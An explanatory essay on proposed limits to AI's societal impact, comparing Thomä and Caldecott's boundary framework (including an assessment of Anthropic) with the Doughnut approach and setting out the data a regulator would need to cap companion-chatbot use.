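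A limit can move and still be binding. Ireland's limit on new data centres moves as engineers build power lines, but it works because they can measure the spare capacity and the grid companies have the final say. Nobody can yet measure how much AI a society can absorb, and nobody has the authority to refuse more of it on those grounds. A company could always promise that better safeguards will raise the limit before the company reaches it. A government could address this by counting only safeguards that already work and making companies prove an improvement before they expand.

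It is hard to see how anyone could show that a boundary was in the wrong place. If AI use doubles and society stays stable, supporters can say that the boundary moved outwards, and if society becomes unstable, they can say that AI crossed it. To test the idea, researchers would have to estimate how much AI use a society can absorb before that use increases.

Thomä and Caldecott intend their boundaries as a tool for monitoring thresholds and finding ways to make society more resilient, not as ready-made law. A moving boundary is good enough for that purpose, because a government can notice that loneliness is rising, or fund youth clubs, without knowing exactly where the boundary lies.

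Their assessment of the AI developer Anthropic is an early example of such monitoring. In *What does Anthropic mean for the safe operating space for AI?*, Caldecott (2026) reports that the company's business directly touches 20 of the 45 boundaries. The business may ease pressure on four of these and increase it on eight, while the evidence on the other eight is mixed. Anthropic's refusal to let customers use its models for fully autonomous weapons counts in its favour, but its commitment to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing counts against it because this gives the company an incentive to fill that capacity.

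These are judgements about the direction of each effect, and Caldecott labels the accompanying charts as illustrations, "not estimates". Investors can use the judgements to decide what to ask Anthropic, but subtracting four from eight wouldn't show that the company does more harm than good, because one of the four effects could matter more than the other eight combined.

### The Doughnut approach

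O'Neill and colleagues propose judging AI by its results, using a framework called the Doughnut. The economist Kate Raworth drew it as two rings. The inner ring marks the minimum that people need, such as health, education and work, and the outer ring marks the planetary boundaries. A society should stay between the two.

To illustrate this, O'Neill and colleagues compare the state of the world in 2022 with a hypothetical future in which AI has spread.

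| | AI improves | AI makes worse |
|---|---|---|
| Social conditions | Health, education, energy access, connectivity | Employment, equality, social cohesion |
| Environment | Land conversion, nutrient pollution | Climate change, water use |

The scenario isn't a forecast, and research on AI's effects is divided. In a review that O'Neill and colleagues cite, about half the studies were positive about AI's effect on wellbeing and half were negative. The studies were most positive about income, cognitive abilities and health, and most negative about inequality, social relationships and employment. More than 80% of studies on the environment were positive, but most covered particular applications and left out AI's effects on the wider economy. A count of studies also doesn't show how large the effects are.

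In the Doughnut, a society has to meet every threshold, so better health can't make up for a loss of social cohesion. Thomä and Caldecott's definition weighs benefits against instability and could allow that trade-off. The Doughnut therefore gives better protection to people who suffer AI's harms without receiving its benefits, provided that its indicators are calculated for each country or region, because a world average would hide those harms.

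The Doughnut's main weakness is that it can't show who is responsible. Unemployment, for example, may rise because of AI or a recession, and the indicator looks the same either way. By contrast, a regulator can trace computing power to a particular company but can't tell what harm it did. The Doughnut also isn't built to track dangers such as cyberattacks. *Governing artificial intelligence for planetary health* (Creutzig, Denton and Hine, 2026) treats safety as a separate area of risk alongside social and planetary harm, and calls for coordinated action on all three.

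O'Neill and colleagues suggest caps on data centres' energy use, "compute budgets" or taxes on environmental damage, so that gains in efficiency don't lead to more consumption. Electricity is a good measure for that purpose. These policies are part of their broader case for an economy that doesn't aim at growth, but a government could track the Doughnut's indicators without accepting that case.

### The data a usable limit would need

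To set a limit on companion chatbots, a regulator would need to know how many hours people in each age group and town spend with them. Only the chatbot companies have these records. The regulator would also need surveys of loneliness in the same towns, repeated over several years.

Simply comparing chatbot users with non-users could mislead, because lonely people may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. Companies could help by introducing a new feature in randomly chosen regions first, so that researchers could compare those regions with the rest. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in loneliness from 20% to 23%, the researchers would need about 2,900 people in each group, and more if people in the same region tend to resemble one another. An ordinary national survey includes too few people from any one town to detect a local rise in loneliness.

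With data from enough towns, researchers could use the grid-cell method from the work on planetary boundaries. They would look for the level of chatbot use that best separates towns where loneliness rose by more than an agreed amount from towns where it didn't. They would have to repeat this whenever safeguards changed, and elected politicians would still have to decide how much more loneliness to accept.

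A government needs the same evidence of cause and effect before it can turn a worsening indicator in the Doughnut into a limit on AI. Thomä and Caldecott's three-year research programme includes work on causal pathways and a plan for experts to score possible indicators. The scores could help them choose what to measure, but the measurements would still have to be made.

The environmental boundaries should be the easiest to quantify, because data centres already have electricity and water meters. Yet Caldecott and Thomä found no figure for Anthropic's energy use, emissions or water consumption in its publications or stock-market filing. The company could publish these figures before anyone agrees on a boundary.
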